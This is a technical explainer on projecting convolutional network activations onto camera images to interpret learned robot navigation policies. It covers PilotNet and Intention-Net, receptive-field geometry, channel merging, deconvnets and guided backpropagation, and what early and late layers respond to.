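# Projecting a visual network's activations onto camera images to see what a robot navigation policy attends to

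## What is a learned navigation policy, and what are its activations?

A navigation policy is a function that turns a robot's camera images, and often a goal, into motion commands such as a speed and a steering angle. In a learned policy, the function is a neural network whose numerical settings come from training on examples instead of from rules an engineer writes for lanes, walls or obstacles. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach to ALVINN, a small network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989 to steer a vehicle. The DAVE project, which the US defence research agency DARPA began funding in 2003, used the same idea to drive a model car for tens of metres through a littered construction site. The chip maker NVIDIA started its own version in 2015, and within about a year its network, PilotNet, was steering a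 full-size car on public roads.

A network of this kind outputs a steering command but no explanation for it. To find out which parts of the scene it uses, researchers take numbers from inside the network and draw them over the camera image as a coloured heat map. People commonly describe this map as showing what the policy "attends to". The conclusions it can support depend on which internal numbers were used to make it. PilotNet is small enough that we can go through it layer by layer and see what those numbers are.

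### One camera frame through PilotNet

In the original design, from *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), the network receives only a strip of the camera image from below the horizon. The strip is 200 pixels wide and 66 high, with three numbers per pixel (one for brightness, two for colour). The first layer rescales these numbers to a standard range, and training doesn't change this layer.

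Five convolutional layers follow. A filter in the first of them is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and writes the sum into one cell of a new grid. Then it moves the filter along by two pixels and repeats the calculation. The size of that step is the stride. For filter $k$ with weights $w_k$, bias $b_k$ and stride $s$, the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ gets

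$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{m}\sum_{n} w_k(c,m,n)\; x_c(si+m,\; sj+n),$$

where $x_c$ is the $c$-th of the input's three planes. The usual next step is the ReLU, $a_k(i,j) = \max(0, z_k(i,j))$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right produces a large value where a bright region borders a dark one to its right. Where the dark region is on the left, the sum is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

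The finished grid, called a feature map, shows how strongly one filter's pattern is present at each place in the image. PilotNet's first layer has 24 filters and so produces 24 feature maps, also known as channels. Each filter in the second layer spans all 24 maps, so it can respond to combinations of the simpler patterns. Each cell in a feature map still depends only on a limited patch of the camera image, called its receptive field, and receptive fields get larger with each layer.

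The grids also shrink, from 200 columns to 98 and then 47, because a filter of width $f$ moving with stride $s$ fits into a row of $n$ cells only $\lfloor (n-f)/s \rfloor + 1$ times.

| Stage | Filter size | Stride | Channels | Rows × columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera strip | – | – | 3 | 66 × 200 |
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 24 | 31 × 98 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 36 | 14 × 47 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 48 | 5 × 22 |
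| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 64 | 3 × 20 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 64 | 1 × 18 |

The channel counts match the code in MIT AlphaPilot's *Imitation Learning Lab*, a course exercise that rebuilds PilotNet for a small robot car. The exercise replaces the ReLU with the ELU, a similar function that lets small negative values through. *AI based Algorithms of Path Planning, Navigation and Control* (2021) lists the same grid sizes for a network with the same first four layers. The fifth convolution, in the last row of the table, produces a grid one cell high and 18 cells wide, so a map from that layer alone can show only vertical stripes when stretched to the size of the frame.

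The network then joins the remaining 18 × 64 = 1,152 numbers into one list and passes it to three fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. A final weighted sum gives the output, $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. Bojarski and colleagues chose the inverse because the radius becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas $1/r$ passes smoothly through zero, from negative for left turns to positive for right turns. They intended the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as a controller, but they note that training does not enforce this division.

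The whole network has about 250,000 weights but about 27 million connections, because each filter applies the same few weights at every position in the image.

A robot repeats this pass for every frame. In *DeepPicar*, Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017) ran the same network on a toy car with a Raspberry Pi computer. They count four fully connected layers because they include the output. Reading a frame, shrinking it and computing the steering angle took about 23 milliseconds. The car could set its wheels to only three positions (30 degrees left, straight and 30 degrees right), so the software rounded the network's output to the nearest one. On such a robot, the output can change noticeably without changing the action.

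Later policies use deeper networks and richer inputs. The 2020 PilotNet uses a modified ResNet, a design with shortcut connections between layers. *Intention-Net* (Gao, Hsu and colleagues, 2017), which controls an indoor robot, takes an instruction such as "turn left" along with the image and returns a speed as well as a steering angle. The convolutional layers in these policies perform the same operations described above.

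### Learning to steer by imitation

PilotNet's weights come from imitation learning: the network learns to reproduce what a human driver did. NVIDIA's team recorded video from a car together with the driver's steering, and by late March 2016 it had about 72 hours. For training, the team kept only stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, took ten frames per second from them, and gave curves more than their natural share. The training procedure then looks for weights $w$ that make the mean squared error small,

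$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_w(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a frame, $y_i$ the steering command that goes with it and $f_w(x_i)$ the command from the network. An algorithm known as backpropagation works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and the procedure moves the weight a little in the better direction. It does this over and over.

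Good drivers rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so a network that copies them slowly drifts off the road. The team therefore added frames that show the car off-centre or at an angle. Some came from cameras to the left and right of the central one, and software produced the rest by warping recorded images. The team labelled each frame with the steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds.

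No one marks lanes, kerbs or walls at any stage. MIT AlphaPilot likewise notes that, for indoor driving, the programmer does not extract corners, walls or floors beforehand. Training tends to strengthen a filter that responds to the edge of the road if that filter helps lower the steering error, and the network learns what a road edge is only in this sense.

But training will just as readily strengthen any other cue that predicts the steering. DAVE tended to drive towards the sun when it was low on the horizon. *An End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Autonomous Driving* reports on a very shallow network, with a single convolutional layer, that failed to stay on its simulated track and followed the wrong line, the shoreline of a lake.

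NVIDIA's own case was harder to spot. The team tested new networks in a simulator that warped recorded video to show the view from the simulated car's position when it strayed from the recorded path. The warping assumed flat ground, so it distorted anything upright, such as a lamppost. In mid-2019 the simulator scores kept rising while the driving on real roads became less stable. The networks were steering by the distortions, which indicated how far the simulated car had moved from the recorded path. In 2020, Bojarski and colleagues described a score for this effect, ranging from 0% for a network that the distortions do not affect to 100% for one that drives exactly where the recorded human drove. Networks that had learned from human trajectories often scored above 50%. Some of the distortions they used were pixel-level effects too subtle for people to see.

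Training on lane centres marked by human labellers fixed the problem and brought the score below 5%. The claim that nobody tells the network what a lane is therefore applies to the original PilotNet but not to the 2020 version, which also predicts lane boundaries. The episode is also a good reason to look inside these networks, because nobody could tell from a high driving score which cue had produced it.

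### Weights, activations and gradients

Someone inspecting a learned navigation policy can look at three kinds of numbers. One kind is the weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, so they are the same on a motorway as in a car park.

Activations are the values in the feature maps, which the network recomputes for each image. PilotNet's convolutional layers produce roughly 107,000 of them per frame. An activation measures how well a filter's pattern matches one place in the image, but not how the later layers use that match.

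The gradient of the steering output $y$ with respect to an activation $a$, written $\partial y/\partial a$, describes that later part. It is the rate at which $y$ would change if $a$ changed very slightly and everything else at that layer stayed the same. It depends on all the weights between $a$ and the output and on which ReLUs are at zero for the current frame, so gradients vary from image to image too.

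A made-up policy with only three activations shows how far these quantities can come apart. Suppose one cell responds to a ceiling lamp, one to the edge of the floor and one to an open doorway, and the steering output is

$$y = 0.01\,a_{\text{lamp}} + 2\,a_{\text{edge}} + 5\,a_{\text{door}}.$$

In the current frame the lamp is bright, the floor edge is moderately clear and there is no doorway, which gives activations of 10, 1 and 0. A map of activations highlights the lamp. A map of gradients highlights the doorway cell, because a doorway there would change the steering a great deal. But the floor edge supplies 2.0 of the total output of 2.1. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, object to gradient methods because a gradient can be large while the actual contribution is small, as with the doorway. The lamp shows that an activation can also be large while its contribution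 is small. In PilotNet, 115,200 weights connect the last convolutional layer to the first fully connected one, and any of them may be close to zero.

### Three meanings of "attends to"

When someone writes that a policy attends to the kerb, the claim may be about activations, about sensitivity or about attention weights. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, give definitions for the first two. Their activation-based map adds up the size of the activations across all channels at each position,

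$$M(i,j) = \sum_{k} |a_k(i,j)|,$$

and they say openly that this rests on an assumption, namely that the size of an activation indicates its importance. Their gradient-based map records how sensitive the result is to each input pixel. They use the gradient of the training error; for a steering policy, the natural choice is the gradient of the steering command.

Attention weights are part of transformers, a different kind of network from PilotNet. A transformer splits its input into pieces (for an image, usually small square patches) and repeatedly updates the numbers that describe each piece by mixing in numbers from the others. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that one piece contributes to the mix for another, and the network recomputes these weights for every input. PilotNet has no attention weights, so a statement about what it attends to must be about activations or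 sensitivity.

People often make a picture from activations and then read it as evidence of sensitivity, or more loosely of what the steering depends on. *Label-guided Attention Distillation for Lane Segmentation* (2023) makes this slip when it defines an activation-based map as showing where the network focuses "for generating output". Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) make it too in their PilotNet paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers...*. They look for the places where the feature maps have "the greatest activations", combine those maps into a mask, and state that it shows which regions "contribute most to the output", although they don't use the steering output to build the mask. They then test the claim by shifting the highlighted pixels and measuring the change in steering.

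A trained network's activation maps carry usable information about how it does its task. Zagoruyko and Komodakis compared image classifiers of different accuracy and found that the stronger ones had peaks of activation on parts of objects where the weaker ones had none. They also trained small networks to match the activation maps of larger ones, and in one pair the small network's error on a standard image set fell from 8.77% to 7.93%. These error rates are averages over many images, so they don't show whether a particular bright patch in a particular frame affected the output.

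Maps from the two sources can also differ considerably for the same network. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) compares them on networks that find flaws in images, scoring each map by how reliably it ranks defective pixels above sound ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network, the plain average of the activations scored 0.627, while Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map by how strongly the chosen output depends on it, scored 0.772. Both maps came from the same feature maps, and Grad-CAM added only information about the output. However, defect detection is very different from driving, and the scores measure how well a map locates flaws, not how well it shows what the output depends on.

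## How is the activity of one layer put back onto the camera image?

The simplest method merges the feature maps of one layer into a single grid, stretches the grid to the size of the camera image and overlays it in colour. The result is called an activation map because it uses only activations. Other methods start from a chosen activation and work backwards through the filters to the pixels. They produce more detailed pictures, but the results depend heavily on how the method treats negative values during the backward pass.

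### Merging the channels

PilotNet's third convolutional layer has 48 channels, so each position on its grid holds 48 numbers. An overlay shows only one number at each position, so researchers usually take the mean or maximum of the 48, or raise each value to some power and add up the results.

The way a layer's channels are combined can change which spot is brightest, even for the same frame and policy. Suppose a layer has three channels, with activations of 3, 3 and 3 at a kerb and 8, 0 and 0 at a lamppost. Taking the mean makes the kerb brighter, at 3 against about 2.7. Taking the maximum makes the lamppost brighter, at 8 against 3, as does taking the sum of squares, at 64 against 27.

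Zagoruyko and Komodakis describe the same tendencies in image classifiers. A plain sum favours places where many channels respond, a maximum depends only on the strongest channel at each place, and a higher power gives more weight to the strongest activations. Their maps lost details of shape as the power increased. Unlike Grad-CAM, these rules ignore whether later layers use a channel.

Another option is to show the channels one at a time instead of merging them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection* to find out what individual channels respond to. For each channel, they found the value it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across a large set of labelled images, and kept only the regions above that value. Because the threshold comes from the whole image set, no regions are kept in a picture where the channel responds only weakly.

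Many overlays instead scale each frame separately, giving its largest value the hottest colour. Even a frame in which the layer detects nothing therefore gets a red spot. When Bojarski and colleagues fed PilotNet a picture of a forest with no road in it, the first two layers produced mostly noise. Per-frame scaling would colour that noise as vividly as the edge of a road.

Clipping the values also creates some of the contrast between a highlight and its clean background. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) sets every value below the median to zero and gives the hottest colour to values at or above the 99.9th percentile. On its 64 × 64 grids, about half the cells therefore go dark regardless of what the network computed, and only about four reach full colour.

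### Stretching the grid

The simplest way to enlarge a grid is to copy each value into a block of pixels, which leaves the size of the cells visible. Most overlays use bilinear interpolation, in which each pixel gets an average of the four nearest cells, weighted by how close they are. If two neighbouring cells in a row lie 8 pixels apart and hold 0 and 8, the seven pixels between them get the values 1 to 7, none of which the network computed. This averaging gives highlights smooth outlines, which can be mistaken for the outlines of objects.

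Interpolation can affect measurements as well as the map's appearance. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) repeated one of its comparisons of saliency maps using a different enlargement method, and the measured effect was half as large. With that change, all the saliency methods it compared seemed less discriminating than a simple gradient.

### How much of the image one cell depends on

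An overlay of a deep layer looks more precise than it is, and PilotNet's filter sizes show by how much. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the width of a receptive field. Applied one layer at a time, it amounts to

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,S_{l-1}, \qquad S_l = s_l\,S_{l-1},$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$, $s_l$ is its stride, $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field in camera pixels and $S_l$ is the distance in camera pixels between neighbouring cells. The starting values are $r_0 = 1$ and $S_0 = 1$. PilotNet's second layer, for instance, has filters of width 5 that read cells 2 pixels apart, so its receptive field is 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 pixels wide.

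| PilotNet layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Distance between neighbouring cells (pixels) | Centre of the first cell (pixel column, from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Convolution 2 | 13 × 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Convolution 3 | 29 × 29 | 8 | 14 |
| Convolution 4 | 45 × 45 | 8 | 22 |
| Convolution 5 | 61 × 61 | 8 | 30 |

The spacing stops growing at 8 pixels because the last two layers have a stride of 1, but the receptive field keeps widening. Neighbouring cells in the fifth layer share 53 of their 61 columns. A bright stripe 8 pixels wide in an overlay of that layer may therefore come from a pattern anywhere in a window 61 pixels wide, almost a third of the frame.

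That window is an upper limit, because pixels near its centre usually count for more. When one layer of 3 × 3 filters sits on another and both have a stride of 1, each upper cell depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The central pixel can reach the cell by nine different paths, while a corner pixel has only one. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence by the gradient of a cell with respect to that pixel, and showed that in a deep stack of convolutions this influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. The curve's width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number, so the influential part becomes a smaller share of the whole as layers are added.

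If all of PilotNet's filter weights were equal, about two thirds of the paths to a cell in the fifth layer would run through the central 23 of the 61 image columns that feed it, a width nearly three times the spacing between cells. Trained weights are not equal, so the real figure varies by channel and frame.

Deeper policies make the problem worse. Intention-Net, the indoor controller, uses a 50-layer ResNet on 224 × 224 pixel images. Araujo and colleagues put the receptive field of that network's last convolutional layer at 483 pixels and the spacing between cells at 32. The last grid therefore has only 7 × 7 cells, and each can in principle depend on every pixel in the image. Luo and colleagues find that shortcut connections like those in a ResNet make the influential region smaller, so a highlight in such a map still carries some information, but its edges don't show where the edges of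 objects are.

### Putting the cells in the right place

A second, easily missed geometric error arises because PilotNet's convolutions add no padding (extra cells around the border), so each layer loses a margin. The 18 cells of the fifth layer have their centres at columns 30, 38, 46 and so on up to 166. A standard resizing routine doesn't account for the lost margins and spreads the cells evenly over all 200 columns, drawing the first at about column 5 and the last at about column 194. Highlights near the middle land in the right place, but those near the sides move outwards by 25 to 28 pixels. In a picture of a road, that shift could move a highlight from the lane marking to the verge.

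Bau and colleagues avoid the error by anchoring each value at the centre of its receptive field before they interpolate. Padding also reduces the error. Araujo and colleagues show that if every layer pads its input by half the filter width, the centres start at the first pixel and continue at regular intervals. According to Bojarski and colleagues, the modified ResNet in later versions of PilotNet pads its 3 × 3 filters in this way. An alignment worked out for the five-layer network therefore does not apply to it.

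The fifth layer's single row of cells covers only the top 61 of the frame's 66 pixel rows, because the strides don't divide the height evenly. The bottom five rows never reach that layer, so they can't affect the steering. An overlay that stretches the layer's grid over the full frame still colours those five rows.

In their 2017 paper on explaining PilotNet, Bojarski and colleagues widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels to account for the spread of the receptive fields, then tested whether those regions controlled the steering. They report that they found the amount by trial. It equals the distance from the centre of a 61-pixel receptive field to its edge.

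### Running the filters in reverse

An overlay shows where a channel responded but not what it responded to. To recover the pattern that triggered a response, Zeiler and Fergus attached a second network, the deconvnet, to a photograph classifier (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). The deconvnet reuses the classifier's filters, without any training of its own, to map one activation back to the pixels.

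Their classifier contains max-pooling layers, which PilotNet lacks. Max pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block of cells. This throws away the position of the largest value, so the method has to record it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the image through the classifier. In every pooling block, record which cell held the largest value. This record is the switch.
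2. In the layer of interest, keep one activation and set all the others to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the cell that its switch points to, and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero.
5. Filter: spread each value over the cells that the filter originally read, in proportion to the filter's weights, and add up the contributions where they overlap.
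6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below until the signal reaches the pixels.

The filtering step uses the transposed filter. If a filter has weights 1, 0 and −1, a value of 2 in one cell of its output puts 2, 0 and −2 back into the three input positions the filter covered.

The output looks like a small fragment of the original photograph, with the parts that contributed most to the activation standing out. Zeiler and Fergus separately projected the nine strongest activations of a channel, each from a different image. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background. This would have been hard to see in an ordinary overlay, because a cell that deep covers both the grass and whatever stands on it.

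They also checked the projections by sliding a grey square over the image. When the square covered the structure that appeared in the projection, the channel's activity dropped sharply. This is good evidence that the projection shows what drives the channel, but not that it shows what determines the network's output. In one of their examples, a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel.

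The deconvnet doesn't work well on a network like PilotNet, which shrinks its grids with strides instead of pooling and so has no switches. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) tried it on a classifier of this kind in *Striving for Simplicity*. It gave usable pictures for the first few layers but no recognisable structure for higher layers. Their explanation is that a channel in an early layer responds to more or less one pattern, which its filters can reproduce on their own. A channel in a higher layer responds to many different arrangements of pixels, so the method needs information from the particular image to choose among them, which the switches would normally supply.

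### The plain gradient and guided backpropagation

A gradient can supply it too. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of a classifier's score with respect to every pixel, which takes a single backward pass. Each pixel has three colour values and hence three derivatives, and they kept the one with the largest magnitude:

$$M(i,j) = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_c(i,j)} \right|.$$

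For a navigation policy, $y$ can be the steering command or any single activation inside the network, because the method doesn't require a classifier. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) make this point about most such techniques in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, and their software library supports networks with continuous outputs.

Simonyan and colleagues also compared the gradient with the deconvnet, operation by operation, and found that the two methods differ only at the ReLU. The filtering step is identical, and unpooling with switches is the same as backpropagating a gradient through max pooling.

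Let $y$ now be the input to a given ReLU on the forward pass, $R$ the signal that reaches it from above on the backward pass, and $T$ the signal it passes down. For the plain gradient, $T = R$ if $y > 0$, and $T = 0$ otherwise. The deconvnet uses the sign of $R$ instead, so $T = R$ if $R > 0$, and $T = 0$ otherwise. Springenberg and colleagues combined the two conditions in guided backpropagation, where $T = R$ only if both $y$ and $R$ are positive, and $T = 0$ otherwise.

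| Method | Signal passed down |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $T = R$ if $y > 0$, otherwise $0$ |
| Deconvnet | $T = R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise $0$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $T = R$ if $y > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise $0$ |

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how much this matters. Take three pixels with values 3, 1 and 2, and four units, A to D, each with a ReLU. The activation to explain is

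$$a = 3a_A + 2a_B - a_C - 2a_D.$$

The signal starts at $a$ with a value of 1, so the signals that reach the four units are the weights 3, 2, −1 and −2. (A deconvnet starts with the activation's own value, here 4, which would multiply its whole picture by 4 and change nothing else.)

| Unit | Weights on the three pixels | $y$ | $R$ | $T$, gradient | $T$, deconvnet | $T$, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
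| A | 1, −1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0, 1, −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1, 0, 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last step multiplies each $T$ by the unit's weights and adds up the results for each pixel. The plain gradient gives (3, −3, −1), the deconvnet gives (3, −1, −2) and guided backpropagation gives (3, −3, 0).

Brightening the third pixel slightly would lower the activation through unit C, as its gradient of −1 correctly indicates. Guided backpropagation gives the pixel zero, so it is missing from the picture even though it affects the result. The deconvnet gives it −2, which is twice the true sensitivity and comes through the wrong unit, B, which was off for this image and contributed nothing.

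Guided backpropagation drops everything that would reduce the chosen activation, which is largely why its pictures look clean. Springenberg and colleagues found them sharper than those of the other two methods. Guided backpropagation still did better when they replaced the strides in their trained network with max pooling, which gave the deconvnet switches to use. It also did better on a separate network trained with max pooling from the start.

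Losing the negative signals is a problem for steering, because a parked car on one side and a kerb on the other may push the command in opposite directions. A guided picture that starts from a positive steering output will tend to leave out whichever one pushes the command in the negative direction. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither the deconvnet nor their own method computes a true gradient. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) raise a more basic doubt about both in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, where they prove that the methods largely reconstruct the input image.

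### One activation or a whole layer

Zeiler and Fergus projected one activation at a time. Each picture made this way shows only which pixels made one channel respond at one position. PilotNet's first layer alone has 72,912 activations per frame, so anyone who wants to cover a layer with this method has to pick a few of them by a rule, such as taking the nine strongest.

The alternative is to project all of a layer's activations together. This shows which parts of the frame the layer responded to, but not which channel responded to what. If the backward pass starts from the activations' values, the largest activations dominate the resulting image.

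With the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, projecting a whole layer at once doesn't give the sum of the separate projections, because both methods block negative signals on the way down. Suppose two activations send signals of 3 and −2 to the same unit below, and that unit was on for this frame. Projected separately, the first passes down 3 and the second passes down nothing, for a total of 3. Projected together, the signals add up to 1, so the unit passes down 1. The plain gradient passes down a total of 1 either way, because its rule for blocking signals depends only on the forward pass.

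Gao and colleagues used the whole-layer option for Intention-Net, but they describe the method only as "projecting all activated features of a layer on an image". This could mean a sum over the channels, resized to match the image, a count of the channels above zero, or a backward pass that starts from the entire layer. These procedures could produce quite different pictures of the same corridor.

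### What a paper has to report

How much papers disclose varies a good deal, as three of the works above show.

| Work | Layer | Channels | Enlargement | Scaling or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* | Output of the fifth stage | One at a time | Bilinear, 64 × 64 to 128 × 128 | Median to zero, 99.9th percentile to maximum |
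| Bau and colleagues | Any convolutional layer | One at a time | Bilinear, anchored at receptive-field centres | Top 0.5% of values over the image set |
| Gao and colleagues | 9th, 18th and 50th | "All activated features" | Not stated | Not stated |

Another team needs every column of this table to repeat a direct overlay. The team also needs to know whether the values come from before or after the ReLU, how the resizing routine aligns the grid with the image, and whether the scaling uses one frame or many. The receptive field and cell spacing should also appear next to the picture, because a reader can't judge the size of a highlight without them.

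If the paper uses a backward projection, it has to state which activations it starts from, what values they start with, what rule it applies at each ReLU, and how it handles pooling layers or strides. It should also explain how it converts signed values for three colour planes into one brightness per pixel. In the three-pixel example, taking absolute values would make the deconvnet's third pixel brighter than its second, while discarding negative values would remove both.

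A paper should also report any retouching. Zeiler and Fergus note under one of their figures that they artificially enhanced the colour contrast, which nobody could have inferred from the picture. The paper should also say how its frames were chosen, because any of these methods will produce some striking images if it is applied to enough frames.

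## What do early and late layers respond to in navigation networks?

In a convolutional network, early layers respond mainly to edges and other small patterns, while later layers respond to larger and more varied ones. Published visualizations of navigation policies mostly fit this order, but they are few and rarely include measurements. Researchers have found better evidence that a layer's depth matters by removing, swapping or comparing layers and measuring how well the robot then did its task.

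### The Intention-Net robot

Gao and colleagues designed Intention-Net for a delivery robot that has to reach a goal in an office building with only a floor plan as its map. The robot is a Pioneer 3-DX, a small wheeled platform, with a webcam that covers 70 degrees and a laser rangefinder used only to locate the robot on the plan. At each step, a path planner computes a route to the goal and turns the next stretch of it into an "intention". The network drives the robot using this intention and the camera image, and must handle whatever the plan leaves out, such as furniture and people.

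The two versions of the network represent the intention differently. In the DLM-net ("discretized local move"), the intention is one of four instructions: turn left, turn right, go forward or stop. In the LPE-net ("local path and environment"), it is a small picture of the map around the robot, with the path already travelled in red and the path ahead in blue. Both versions pass the camera image through a ResNet-50, which reduces it to a list of 2,048 numbers. The DLM-net joins this list to 64 numbers that represent the instruction. The LPE-net runs the map picture through a second copy of the ResNet and joins the two lists. A final weighted sum gives the speed and the steering angle.

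Both networks learned by imitation. In simulation they copied the dynamic window approach, an established obstacle-avoidance method, and for the real robot they copied a person with a joystick. Both finished all five simulated tasks without human help. A version without the intention finished only the simplest task, which had no junctions, because the same view of a junction can call for different turns. The real robot trained on one floor of a building and could also drive on another that looked quite different. It slowed to a stop at a glass door that wasn't in its training data or on the floor plan.

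This network combines the intention with the camera features only after the last convolutional layer, so a given camera frame produces the same convolutional activations whether the instruction is to turn left or right. An overlay of those activations therefore can't show how the instruction changes the steering.

### Wall lines and open floor

Gao and colleagues placed camera views from the simulator and the real robot beside the activated features of the network's 9th, 18th and 50th layers. They report that the lower layers capture the lines where the wall meets the floor or ceiling, most clearly in simulation. They call the higher-layer features "more abstract and difficult to interpret" and say that these sometimes capture the free space (the floor the robot can drive over), pointing to one example.

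This evidence is anecdotal. Gao and colleagues show a few frames, without counting how often each pattern appeared or comparing the patterns with hand-marked wall lines or floor. They also don't specify which of the two versions produced the pictures, what the projection rule was, or how they counted layers. ResNet-50 is named for the 49 convolutional layers on its main path and one fully connected layer at the end. Gao and colleagues removed that last layer, so by the usual count their ResNet has no 50th layer, and by "the 50th layer" they presumably mean the final convolution. If they counted every operation separately, as some software does, the 50th would come less than a third of the way through the network.

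On the usual count, the receptive-field formula from the previous section gives the following values for the 224 × 224 pixel camera image.

| Layer | Grid | Distance between neighbouring cells (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 56 × 56 | 4 | 35 × 35 |
| 18th | 28 × 28 | 8 | 83 × 83 |
| Last convolution | 7 × 7 | 32 | 483 × 483 |

A thin line can show up in the 9th layer because that layer has 56 cells across the frame, whereas a highlight "on the floor" in the last layer may be only a few cells. The last layer also has 2,048 channels, and if the picture merges them all, it could be hard to read even if each channel responded to something simple.

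The location of a highlight in the last layer is also less informative than it looks. A standard ResNet-50 averages each of its final feature maps over all 49 positions, which is consistent with the list of 2,048 numbers that Gao and colleagues describe. The part of the network that computes the steering then receives each channel's average strength but not where the channel responded. To distinguish a wall on the left from a wall on the right, the network has to use different channels, and a merged overlay hides which channel is active. PilotNet instead passes on every cell of its last layer separately.

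There is a good geometric reason for an indoor policy to use the line between wall and floor. If a level camera sits at height $h$ above a flat floor, a point on the floor at distance $d$ straight ahead appears

$$y = \frac{f\,h}{d}$$

pixels below the horizon, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a camera half a metre up with a focal length of 160 pixels, the foot of a wall appears 80 pixels below the horizon at 1 metre, 40 pixels at 2 metres and 20 pixels at 4 metres. The height of the line in the image therefore gives the distance to the wall. But the lower layers also marked the line between wall and ceiling. That line can help too, since the edges of a corridor all run towards the same point in the distance, but a filter that responds to any strong edge would mark both lines whether or not the policy used them. A simulated corridor probably has few other edges to distract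 from them.

### The road and the forest

In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA showed the activation maps that PilotNet's first two layers produced for one image of an unpaved road and one of a forest. The maps for the road clearly trace its outline, while those for the forest are noisy. They conclude from these two images that the network learned to detect useful road features with only the steering angle as a training signal, and that it finds no useful information in the forest.

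Each cell in these two layers has a receptive field only 5 or 13 pixels wide, so it can respond to a short piece of edge but not to a road. When many pieces line up, a person looking at the picture recognises a road. A forest contains short edges in every direction, so the same filters would produce a scattered pattern there even if they were not specific to roads. The two pictures are consistent with learned road detection, but they would look much the same if the layers held general-purpose edge filters. Finding out whether the edges would appear without any training requires a comparison with an untrained network.

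### Why depth changes the picture

A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels, and patches that small differ mostly in brightness, colour and the direction of any edge. For example, a filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 0 on a plain floor with pixel values 5, 5 and 5, and 4 at the foot of a brighter wall, where the values are 5, 5 and 9. Filters like this mark the border of the floor and leave the middle dark, even when the robot depends on that floor being clear.

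A small patch of grey floor can have the same pixels as a small patch of grey wall, so a network needs the surroundings to identify free space. A later layer can use those surroundings because each of its cells combines many earlier ones. Two edges that meet can indicate a corner, and a plain region with wall lines on both sides can indicate a corridor floor. A layer that responds to free space itself must therefore come late enough for its receptive field to include the borders of that space.

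Receptive fields can quickly become wider than the image. *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images 76 pixels wide. The receptive field is 43 pixels wide after the first of the network's four stages, 99 after the second, and 435 by the fourth, when the grid has shrunk to 3 × 3.

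Training determines which patterns a layer responds to within its receptive field. The standard description of what each layer learns comes from Zeiler and Fergus, who used their deconvnet on a classifier trained with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. The third responded to textures such as mesh patterns, the fourth to parts typical of one category, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in various poses. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper ones needed 40 to 50.

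These descriptions come from people looking at a selection of channels. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) quantifies a similar progression in a different kind of network. Human annotators categorised about 6,600 features from three image transformers, 200 from each layer they examined. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects became more prominent in later ones. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, an extra model that breaks a layer's activity into simpler components, so they are not the raw channels that an overlay shows.

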